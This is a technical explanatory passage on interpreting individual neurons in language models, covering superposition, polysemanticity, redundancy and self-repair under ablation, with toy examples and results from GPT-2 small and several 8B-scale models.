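A neuron that responds to both subtraction and French verbs can still contribute a lot to subtraction. If the correct answer leads by two logits and the neuron supplies three, removing the neuron makes the answer wrong. Another neuron might respond only to subtraction but add just 0.05 to the correct answer's logit. The number of meanings a neuron has doesn't determine how much it contributes to a task, so researchers have to measure the contribution by ablating the neuron on that task.

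A defender of single-neuron explanations can also reply that a neuron with many meanings overall may have one clear role within a narrow task. Phone numbers and French verbs never appear in prompts that contain only subtractions, so on those prompts the example neuron's activity would always indicate a result from 150 to 180. Results from Huang and colleagues offer some support for this reply. Choosing neurons by their activity on a task's own prompts identified causally important groups much better than choosing them by labels based on general text. But this evidence is about groups of neurons and doesn't show that each neuron had a single role.

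Labeling a polysemantic neuron by its role in one task works only if researchers define the task in advance and test the label on new examples. If the task is a single prompt, any neuron appears to have one role. But even "arithmetic" may be too broad, since many arithmetic neurons get different labels when the same calculation appears as symbols, code or words.

A neuron can have a clear role in one task and still be unsafe to remove. Ablating the imagined subtraction neuron might damage the model's French, and a test that used only subtractions would miss the damage. Researchers who want to explain subtraction can ignore that damage, but anyone who plans to edit the model needs to test it on other kinds of text.

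## Superposition, or more features than neurons

A neuron might respond to both subtraction and French verbs because the model represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that do this. They explained that it can be useful because most features are absent from most inputs, so features that share neurons rarely interfere with each other.

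In their account, each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and a layer's activity $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength $f_i$. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product with its direction:

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i\,\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the second is interference from the other features. Interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer of $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ such directions. If the layer represents more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap.

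### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The neurons can take negative values, as Llama's gated neurons can. Any two directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature adds −0.5 to the readouts of the other two. If the next layer replaces negative readouts with zero, this interference disappears whenever only one feature is active.

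| Active features | Neuron activations | Readouts of A, B and C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, their readouts are half as strong as they should be. The problem is worse in the last row, where all three features are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same triangle in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that no method of reading the neurons could distinguish three equally active features from none.

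Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. The network could instead give A and B a neuron each and always guess C's average, for an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. In the triangle, the squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$.

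| Probability that a feature is active | Error if C has no neuron | Error if all three share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0165 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Sharing neurons among features is about 65 times better when each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, but worse when each is active on more than a third of inputs.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call the two sources of error alternating and simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, one feature is active and the model must detect that another is not, which a threshold handles well. In simultaneous interference, both features are active and the model must recover both, which is much harder. Features that exclude each other, such as the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position in a text, can't interfere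 simultaneously. The possible results of a subtraction also exclude each other, so by this reasoning they should be well suited to sharing neurons.

### What small trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector and then reconstruct it as

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a learned bias and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive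 dot product of about 0.31, which a threshold at zero doesn't remove, so such networks learn a negative bias that cuts off small positive values as well.

Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than dimensions, no matter how rare the features were. Superposition therefore depends on both rare features and a nonlinearity that can discard interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also found that correlated features tend to get directions at right angles. One network had ten dimensions and two groups of ten features. The features in each group always occurred together, and their directions barely overlapped. If language models behave similarly, the features that matter within one narrow task may interfere with each other much less than with features outside that task. But this network's hidden layer had no nonlinearity, so the result doesn't imply that each feature would have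 its own neuron.

### What ablation measures in the example

The triangle shows how superposition affects the usual tests of a neuron. For each feature, the table gives the strength of its readout relative to the intact network when only that feature is active.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | 100% | 25% | 25% |

A researcher who tested only A would conclude that neuron 1 is the neuron for A, because it is necessary (A disappears without it) and sufficient (A is unchanged when neuron 2 is removed). But neuron 1 also supplies a quarter of the readout of B and of C. So although neuron 1 carries all of A, A does not describe most of what the neuron does, and the second premise of the single-neuron argument is false.

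Neuron 2 supplies 75 percent of the readout for B and the same share for C. Setting it to zero leaves the activations at (−0.5, 0) whether B or C is active, so nothing downstream can tell them apart. The remaining 25 percent of the readout shows only that one of the two is active, so the 75 percent figure understates how much information is lost.

Each ablation measures how much of every feature's direction lies along one neuron's axis. That depends on how the triangle is rotated, so neither ablation measures "the neuron for" a feature. Rotating the triangle by 30 degrees would leave the overlaps between features unchanged, but neuron 2 would then carry all of C, and no neuron would carry all of A. The claim about a small set of neurons holds in both cases, because the two neurons together carry all three features.

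### Two features rotated by 45 degrees

Neurons can also respond to several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Suppose two neurons represent two features, D and E, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic if D and E are unrelated. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. When D and E are active together, the activations are (0, 1.41) and both readouts are exactly 1.

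When only one of the features is active, setting either neuron to zero halves that feature's readout. So damage to several features from ablating one neuron is not evidence of superposition. Superposition differs in that no rotation can line up three directions with two axes, whereas rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives D and E an axis each.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity in general to this kind of change of basis. It cites image-classifier neurons, including one that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. The explanation works well for the residual stream but is less satisfying for MLP neurons, which form a privileged basis. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy network and made the features common, each neuron represented a single feature.

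### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

The superposition account of polysemantic neurons claims that the model represents features as directions and that it has more features than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers can demonstrate polysemanticity by studying one neuron, but must identify more features than neurons to demonstrate superposition conclusively. Several other explanations of polysemanticity omit one or both of the superposition account's claims.

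Training may leave features mixed by accident. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and co-authors (2024) found polysemantic neurons in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can place two features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty on activity can then keep them there. This is more likely with rare features, because the mixture seldom causes errors and so training does little to undo it.

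A computation may also call for a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

The product $xy$ equals $((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2)/4$, so 6 × 8 is (196 − 4)/4 = 48. In a network that multiplies two numbers this way, a neuron that helps to compute $(x+y)^2$ will be active when either number is large. Someone who studied the two numbers separately might call the neuron polysemantic, although it responds only to their sum. The network has only two quantities to represent.

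In other cases the concept may be unfamiliar. To someone who has never heard of entropy, a neuron that tracked it would seem to respond to two unrelated things, heating and the mixing of gases. A model might also store memorized data in a much larger version of the three-neuron binary code for the numbers 0 to 7, with no useful list of features to count. Ait Hou and Hwa found that some neurons only appear to mix concepts because they respond to a word with several senses.

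Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model. Superposition is a natural explanation for neurons that respond to long lists of unrelated phrases, since it is hard to see what computation would need those mixtures. The cause affects which methods can recover the features. If the features are only rotated, a better choice of axes gives each feature its own axis. If they are in superposition, separating them this way takes more axes than there are neurons, and methods that look for a few underlying variables will miss most of the features.

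### Evidence from language models

Gurnee and colleagues found what they believed was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word in other phrases. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

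Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other things, sometimes more strongly, but those things differed from neuron to neuron. When they added up the three activations, "social security" was almost perfectly distinguishable from every other phrase they observed. Superposition predicts this pattern, and a single-neuron explanation would fail here because none of the three neurons identifies the phrase alone. The evidence is still indirect, because the test shows what can be recovered from the activations and doesn't count the layer's features.

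The same models also had neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as French text or code in the Go language. This is consistent with the toy networks, in which the most important features keep their own neurons longest. Setting one French neuron to zero raised a 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8 percent, but ablating one in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2 percent. So a neuron can have a clean label and still account for very little of the model's performance. The smaller effect need not mean more superposition, since Gurnee and colleagues also found that larger models sometimes split one broad feature into several finer ones.

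Researchers disagree about whether anyone has shown that a language model has more features than dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders have provided direct evidence, because they extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder extracts, and it can split one of the model's features into several. To settle the question, someone would have to list more specific features than there are dimensions and show that a stated method can read all of them from one layer to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues found no report of this for any trained language model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition among the field's "core hypotheses".

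Other predictions have had partial support. If features are packed into random-looking directions, their average squared overlap should be inversely proportional to the layer's width, and one toy model predicts that the loss falls at the same rate. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison with openly available language models in which the loss was inversely proportional to width to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The comparison treated each token as a feature and examined only the final matrix that produces the logits, so it provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

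According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and co-authors (2026) later found that partial overlap between feature directions can be useful, because it can help features that tend to occur together to reconstruct each other. The triangles and pentagons also depend on the particular toy network, and a version with a different objective packs its features into one large block instead.

### Storing features and computing with them

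So far the triangle has only stored features computed elsewhere. A transformer's residual stream can do the same, and this kind of superposition doesn't really limit single-neuron explanations. Suppose the two numbers in the example are coordinates of the residual stream, and three neurons in the next MLP block each read a different one of the three directions and ignore negative values. As long as only one feature is active at a time, each neuron responds to just one of A, B and C, even though the residual stream stores all three in superposition.

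Superposition limits such explanations much more if features share neurons while those neurons compute something new. Elhage and colleagues tested whether this happens by training networks to output the absolute value of each input feature. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, one active for positive values and one for negative values. One of their experiments had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Every neuron served a single feature when each feature was active on 30 percent of inputs. When each was active on only 0.1 percent, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network computed useful approximations for more than 20 features.

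A construction by Hänni and co-authors (2024), which Shi and colleagues describe, shows how little one neuron may contribute to such a computation. The network has to detect every pair of active features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and computes

$$h_n = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_n} f_i - 1\Big)$$

where $S_n$ is its subset and each $f_i$ is 0 or 1. The neuron is therefore active only if at least two of its features are present. To detect one particular pair, the next layer averages all the neurons that receive both members. Other active pairs can trigger some of these neurons, but rarely most of them at once.

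If 20 neurons receive both members of a pair, setting one of those neurons to zero lowers the readout from 1 to 0.95. If that neuron receives 100 features, it also helps to detect 4,949 other pairs. It has no short label, and ablating it barely changes the readout for any single pair, but the network detects pairs only through neurons like it. The first, second and fifth premises of the single-neuron argument fail, while the third, that the model uses the neuron, remains true.

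A network can also store more features than it can compute. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and make readable grows exponentially with its dimensions, if few are active at once. For computation, Shi and colleagues cite a much lower limit from Adler and Shavit (2024): a network with a fixed number of layers, each $m$ neurons wide, can produce at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ outputs, which is still far more than its number of neurons. This limit applies to a design that must handle any task in a certain family, and a network built for one task may do better.

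It is less clear how often training leads to shared computation. Braun and co-authors (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it beat a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and co-authors (2026) showed that the advantage disappeared once they removed an unintended linear term from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that, without this term, a network trained on squared error handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they penalized large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons instead, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. These experiments don't show which solution language models reach, because language models train on a different objective and a far more varied task.

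Gurnee and colleagues interpret their compound-word neurons as sharing a computation, since the early layers have to combine "social" and "security" into a phrase that neither token contains. If they are right, single-neuron explanations will often fail in those layers. But they also describe a form of superposition in which such explanations would work within one context. For example, 100 neurons could each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Together they would represent 200 features, and the rest of the model could use information about the type of text to interpret each activation. A single neuron could then fully represent one feature of Python code, and its label would be wrong only on romance novels.

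## Redundancy and compensation when neurons are removed

In the pair-detecting network, ablating one neuron has a small effect because that neuron supplies only a twentieth of the readout. Ablating a neuron that supplies much more can have an equally small effect if other parts of the model compensate for its loss. The fourth premise of the single-neuron argument, that ablating a neuron reveals its full contribution, would then be false.

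### Two copies and two halves

Components are redundant if several of them can supply the same contribution, so that losing one has little effect. Researchers observe self-repair during an ablation, when other components change their output and partly make up for the missing one. Both differ from distributed representation, in which no single component represents the whole quantity.

Two networks, each with two neurons, show the difference. In one, each neuron sends a signal of 0.5 and the output is the sum of the two signals. In the other, each neuron sends a signal of 1 and the output is the maximum of the two.

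| | Two halves (sum) | Two copies (larger signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons intact | 1 | 1 |
| Either neuron ablated | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both neurons ablated | 0 | 0 |

If each neuron supplies half of the output, ablating either one lowers the output by 0.5, and the two reductions add up to the whole output. If the neurons are copies, ablating either one changes nothing, so someone who ablates neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Keeping only one neuron also distinguishes the two cases, because the full output is preserved only if the neurons are copies.

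Copies can differ in strength. If the signals are 1 and 0.8, ablating the stronger neuron lowers the output by 0.2, ablating the weaker one leaves it unchanged, and ablating both lowers it by 1. The stronger neuron would seem, from ablating it alone, to account for only a fifth of the output.

Removing neurons two at a time would reveal a pair of redundant copies, but a single MLP block in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons and therefore about 103 million pairs. The test would also fail if there were a third copy. Researchers need some way to guess which components can compensate for which others.

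A model can give the same answer after losing a neuron even without redundancy. In the example of ten equal neurons, removing any one left the answer correct, though nothing replaced it, because the correct answer had a comfortable lead. When components are redundant, removing them together reduces the lead by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each separately. Redundancy or a large lead could explain the partial accuracy drops in arithmetic, where Llama-3-8B still solved about two thirds of the relevant problems without one kind of heuristic neuron.

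### How researchers found self-repair

The two copies in the example are redundant without any self-repair, since neither signal changes when the other is removed. Wang and colleagues found components in GPT-2 small that do change when others are removed. In their sentence about Mary and John, "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the final position. When the researchers ablated these heads, "backup name movers" partly compensated for the loss. Some other heads normally lower the score of the correct name, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

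In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported something similar for whole layers during factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely token. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

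Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, ablating one attention head at a time. They began with a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. If nothing else responds to the ablation, the logit should fall by exactly that amount. They defined self-repair as the discrepancy:

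$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for a removed component, occurred for many attention heads in the later layers of several models, on the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head.

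Some of the repair, possibly 30 percent, came from the rescaling step before the final matrix. This step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

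If the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, but it also raises the logits of rival tokens. A rival at 13 rises to 13.26, so the rescaling adds only 0.03 to the correct token's lead. A researcher who measures leads instead of single logits will see much less of this kind of repair.

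A few MLP neurons also contributed to self-repair. They normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and this cancellation disappears when a head's output is removed, an effect Rushing and Nanda call "anti-erasure". The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt, and the researchers thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Removing the backups as well

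In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the name movers in GPT-2 small to measure how much damage their backups prevent. Name movers and their backups are attention heads, not neurons, so the results show how compensation can work in a transformer but not how common it is among neurons.

The measure of performance was the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The margin was 2.57 in the intact model, and setting the three main name-mover heads to zero lowered it by only 0.28. The table shows how much each group of heads added directly to the margin.

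| Heads | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The name movers' direct contribution was almost as large as the whole margin, yet ablating them reduced the margin by only 11 percent. The backups offset 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other heads offset slightly more, 1.17, mostly because they no longer counted against the correct name.

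Gong and colleagues then compared the damage from removing heads together with the sum of the damage from removing them one at a time.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses, while for random sets of the same size the losses roughly added up. Each group looks dispensable when removed alone because the other is still there, as in the example of two copies. About half of the margin survived the removal of all eleven heads, so redundancy between the two groups is only part of the explanation.

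This comparison required a list of backups. To find them without one, Gong and colleagues gave each head $u$ a score that compares the effect of ablating it before and after they remove a chosen set $S$:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S) - \mathcal{E}(u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(u)$ is the size of the change in the output from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\mathcal{E}(u \mid S)$ is the size of the further change from ablating $u$ when $S$ is already ablated. They measured size by the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each token by its normal probability, so adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change. A head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.30 when $S is ablated scores 0.29, while a head with an effect of 0.50 in both conditions scores 0, even though ablating it changes the output more.

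With the three name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. Ranking heads by their ordinary ablation effect managed this only 60 percent of the time. The method is still far from a perfect detector, because just four of its top eight heads were on the list of known backups. (Some of the others may be real backups that nobody had listed.)

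To test whether any damage of similar size would make the same heads look important, the researchers removed other sets of three heads from similar layers, chosen to change the margin and the output by similar amounts. The success rate fell to about 40 percent, worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads.

They also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs, which kept the backups from reacting. The margin fell by another 0.57, which is good evidence that the change in the backups' behavior, and not just their presence, protects the answer.

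### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues proved that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. Their proof uses a small constructed network. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

$$\text{output} = q + (1 - q)\,a_b$$

The main path supplies $q$, which is 1 when the path is present and 0 when it is gone. A backup component has activation $a_b$, and a third component, which has no connection to the output, has activation $a_n$. Both $a_b$ and $a_n$ are normally 1.

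| | Backup | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of a slight change in activation | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it without the main path | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical for both components, so any score that uses only those rows must give them the same value. Ordinary single ablations therefore can't distinguish the two, and neither can faster methods that estimate an ablation's effect from gradients. When the main path is removed, the backup supplies the entire output.

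The proof shows that this failure is possible, not that it is typical, and it covers only measurements of one component at a time. In the intact GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers did almost as well as the conditional score (93 percent), although only three of the top eight heads were known backups. Researchers can therefore narrow the search for backups by looking at relations between components before removing any.

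Real backups may not be fully dormant either. The eight backups in GPT-2 small added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases were almost equal, so the backups seem to respond gradually to the weakening signal rather than switch on all at once.

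### One neuron in a true/false verdict

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied compensation among neurons. They gave four models factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that had the same wording except for one changed fact, and they kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. For each statement, they measured how far the logits for the right verdict exceeded those for the wrong one, then added the two margins in each pair.

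In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neuron 11065 in layer 18 promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Replacing only this neuron's activation on each statement with its activation on that statement's partner lowered the combined margin from 7.78 to 3.67, a loss of 52.7 percent. In the other three models, the researchers changed a pair of neurons.

| Model | Neurons changed | Margin before | Margin after | Share lost |
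|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This effect is very large for one of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and is strong evidence that a single neuron can account for much of a narrow ability. Like the sentiment task, this task has only two possible answers.

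However, the percentage reflects more than the loss of the neuron's information, because swapping in the partner's activation removes evidence for the right verdict and also adds evidence for the wrong one. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the margin for "true" on true statements and subtracts 1 on false ones. Making it neutral on a true statement lowers the margin by 1, while swapping lowers it by 2. If Llama's margin responds in proportion, making neuron 11065 neutral would reduce it by about 26 percent, which is a better estimate of what the model loses without the neuron's information.

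After the swap, the average margin still favored the right verdict for both true and false statements. The neuron therefore accounts for a large share of the model's confidence, but the average verdict doesn't depend on it alone. The neuron also depends on earlier layers to compute whether the statement is true.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues wanted to know whether compensating neurons switch on after a loss or were responding to the main neuron all along. Removing the signal completely can't settle this, because it compares only two states. They therefore varied the signal's strength, which they call the dose. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, and $m$ is the midpoint between them, then setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

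$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

The intact model has a dose of 1. At 0 the neuron favors neither verdict, and at −1 it has its partner's activation.

The dose scale also shows why ordinary ablations can mislead. Setting a neuron's activation to zero is meant to remove its signal, but it can strengthen or reverse the signal instead. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2, which pushes toward "false" more strongly than the false statement itself does. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = 2, which doubles the signal for the correct verdict.

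Replacing the activation with an average comes closer to a dose of 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 when $a$ and $a'$ are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a small number. Some doses in these experiments exceeded 5 in absolute value. Copying an activation from a random statement of the same type usually gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. Uneven doses may therefore explain some of the variation that looks like noisy self-repair.

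### Compensation along a straight line

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later components contributed to the right verdict. They swapped a component's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the main neuron at the same dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{slope} \times \lambda$$

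The "own" term is what the component contributes when the main neuron is neutral. The slope shows how it responds to the main neuron's signal. Take an invented neuron with an own term of 0.1 and a slope of −0.2:

| Dose | Contribution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | Opposes the right verdict |
| 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | Neither |
| 0 (main neuron neutral) | 0.1 | Supports the right verdict |
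| −1 (main neuron swapped) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | Supports it more strongly |

The neuron follows the same rule throughout. It already counteracted the main signal in the intact model, and it does so less when that signal weakens. A researcher who saw only the intact model and the swap would wrongly conclude that the ablation had activated a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. They tested 81 components downstream of the main neurons, 54 of them neurons and the rest mostly parts of attention heads. Of the 68 components whose slope was reliably different from zero, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions are weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the researchers chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth.

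The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance when tested at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. Slightly curved lines explained more of it, so the relation isn't exactly straight. It is still smooth, whereas the response of a component that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat and then jumped.

The models' weights also support the idea that the response exists before any ablation. Later components tended to have steeper slopes, positive or negative, when their input vectors were closely aligned with the main neuron's output vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The alignment couldn't predict the sign of the slope, so finding out whether a component is a counterweight or a relay still takes an experiment.

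The compensation that Ahmad and colleagues could trace to specific components was fairly small. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the counterweights they traced restored about 6 to 11 percent of the margin the intervention had erased. The effect was weaker still in Llama, whose strongest counterweight had a slope of −0.03, compared with −1.16 in Qwen. Most of the margin left after a swap must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from components that never depended on the main neurons.

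### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair always happens because compensating components already oppose the signal and an ablation releases that opposition. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that an ablation activates. The two accounts can predict the same result for a single ablation.

Suppose the right answer leads by 2.2 logits, and one neuron directly adds 2 of them. Under the counterweight account, a second neuron subtracts 0.8 in response to the first, and the rest of the model adds 1. Under the backup account, the second neuron adds nothing while the first is present but adds 0.8 if the first is removed, and the rest of the model adds 0.2.

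| Lead of the right answer | With a counterweight | With a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Main neuron ablated | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second neuron ablated | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Both ablated | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The main neuron adds 2 directly, but ablating it causes a drop of only 1.2 in both cases. The cases differ only in the last two rows. While the main neuron is intact, removing a counterweight helps the model and removing a backup does no harm. Once the main neuron is gone, removing the counterweight makes no difference, but removing the backup does a lot of harm.

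The straight-line formula can describe both neurons. The counterweight's own term is 0 and its slope is −0.8, so it contributes −0.8 in the intact model and nothing when the main neuron is silent. The backup's own term is 0.8 and its slope is also −0.8, so the two terms cancel in the intact model and it contributes nothing. Even the perfectly dormant backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues fits if $q$ can take values between 0 and 1. Its contribution is $1 - q$, a line with an own term of 1 and a slope of −1.

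Much of the disagreement is therefore about the own term. A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. For example, with an own term of 0.3, a slope of −0.2 and a main signal of 1, it would contribute +0.1 in the intact model and +0.3 once the main signal was removed. The backups in GPT-2 small seem to work this way, since together they supported the right name in the intact model and supported it more strongly without the name movers. "Counterweights" accurately describes their slopes, but "already opposing" would be a poor description of what they do.

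GPT-2 small appears to contain both kinds of compensation. Ahmad and colleagues tested the ten heads that come after two of its main name movers, and seven each fitted a line with a negative slope. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The next steepest, −0.13, belonged to a backup name mover. This agrees with the finding that about half of the compensation came from outside the known backups. But relaxed opposition can't explain why removing the backups along with the name movers does so much extra damage, so the backups must supply something themselves.

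The accounts would differ in substance if a component stayed off until the main neuron's signal fell below some level. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. The steady rise that Gong and colleagues measured is evidence against it for the name movers, though averaging over eight heads and many prompts could make several abrupt switches look gradual.

This evidence comes from one two-answer task and one GPT-2 circuit, so it doesn't establish that self-repair has only one explanation. Rescaling is a separate mechanism that doesn't require one component to oppose another. It explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but their swaps replace one signal with another instead of deleting it, so the residual stream is less likely to shrink. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent can still be right for ordinary ablations.

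### How to read a small ablation effect

In the example with a backup, the main neuron supplies 2 of the 2.2 logits when the model runs normally, but ablating it lowers the total by only 1.2. With a stronger backup, the loss could be zero, so a small effect would be poor evidence that the neuron does little. The neuron would not be necessary, because the backup can replace it, but it could still be the component the model normally uses.

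In the example with a counterweight, the neuron adds 2 to the lead directly and triggers an opposing effect of 0.8, so the lead is 1.2 higher with the neuron than without it. The direct effect of 2 overstates what the model gains from having the neuron, while the ablation loss of 1.2 measures that gain accurately.

Researchers can detect compensation for a neuron by comparing its direct effect with its ablation loss, but this comparison can't show what kind of compensation it is. To find out, they can ablate the suspected compensator alone and then together with the neuron. If the neuron's direct effect and ablation loss are both small, it probably matters little to the task, unless it is a backup or affects the output through later components.

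The same problem affects claims about larger groups. Ablating every neuron of one kind removes any copies within that kind, but neurons of another kind may still take over. A proposed circuit that leaves out the backups can reproduce the model's normal behavior but will respond differently from the model when parts of it are removed. Gong and colleagues measured this by comparing how much a circuit and the whole model each lost when the name movers were removed. The losses differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups. Adding the eight heads with the highest conditional scores reduced the difference to 0.24.

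## Neurons compared with other units of explanation

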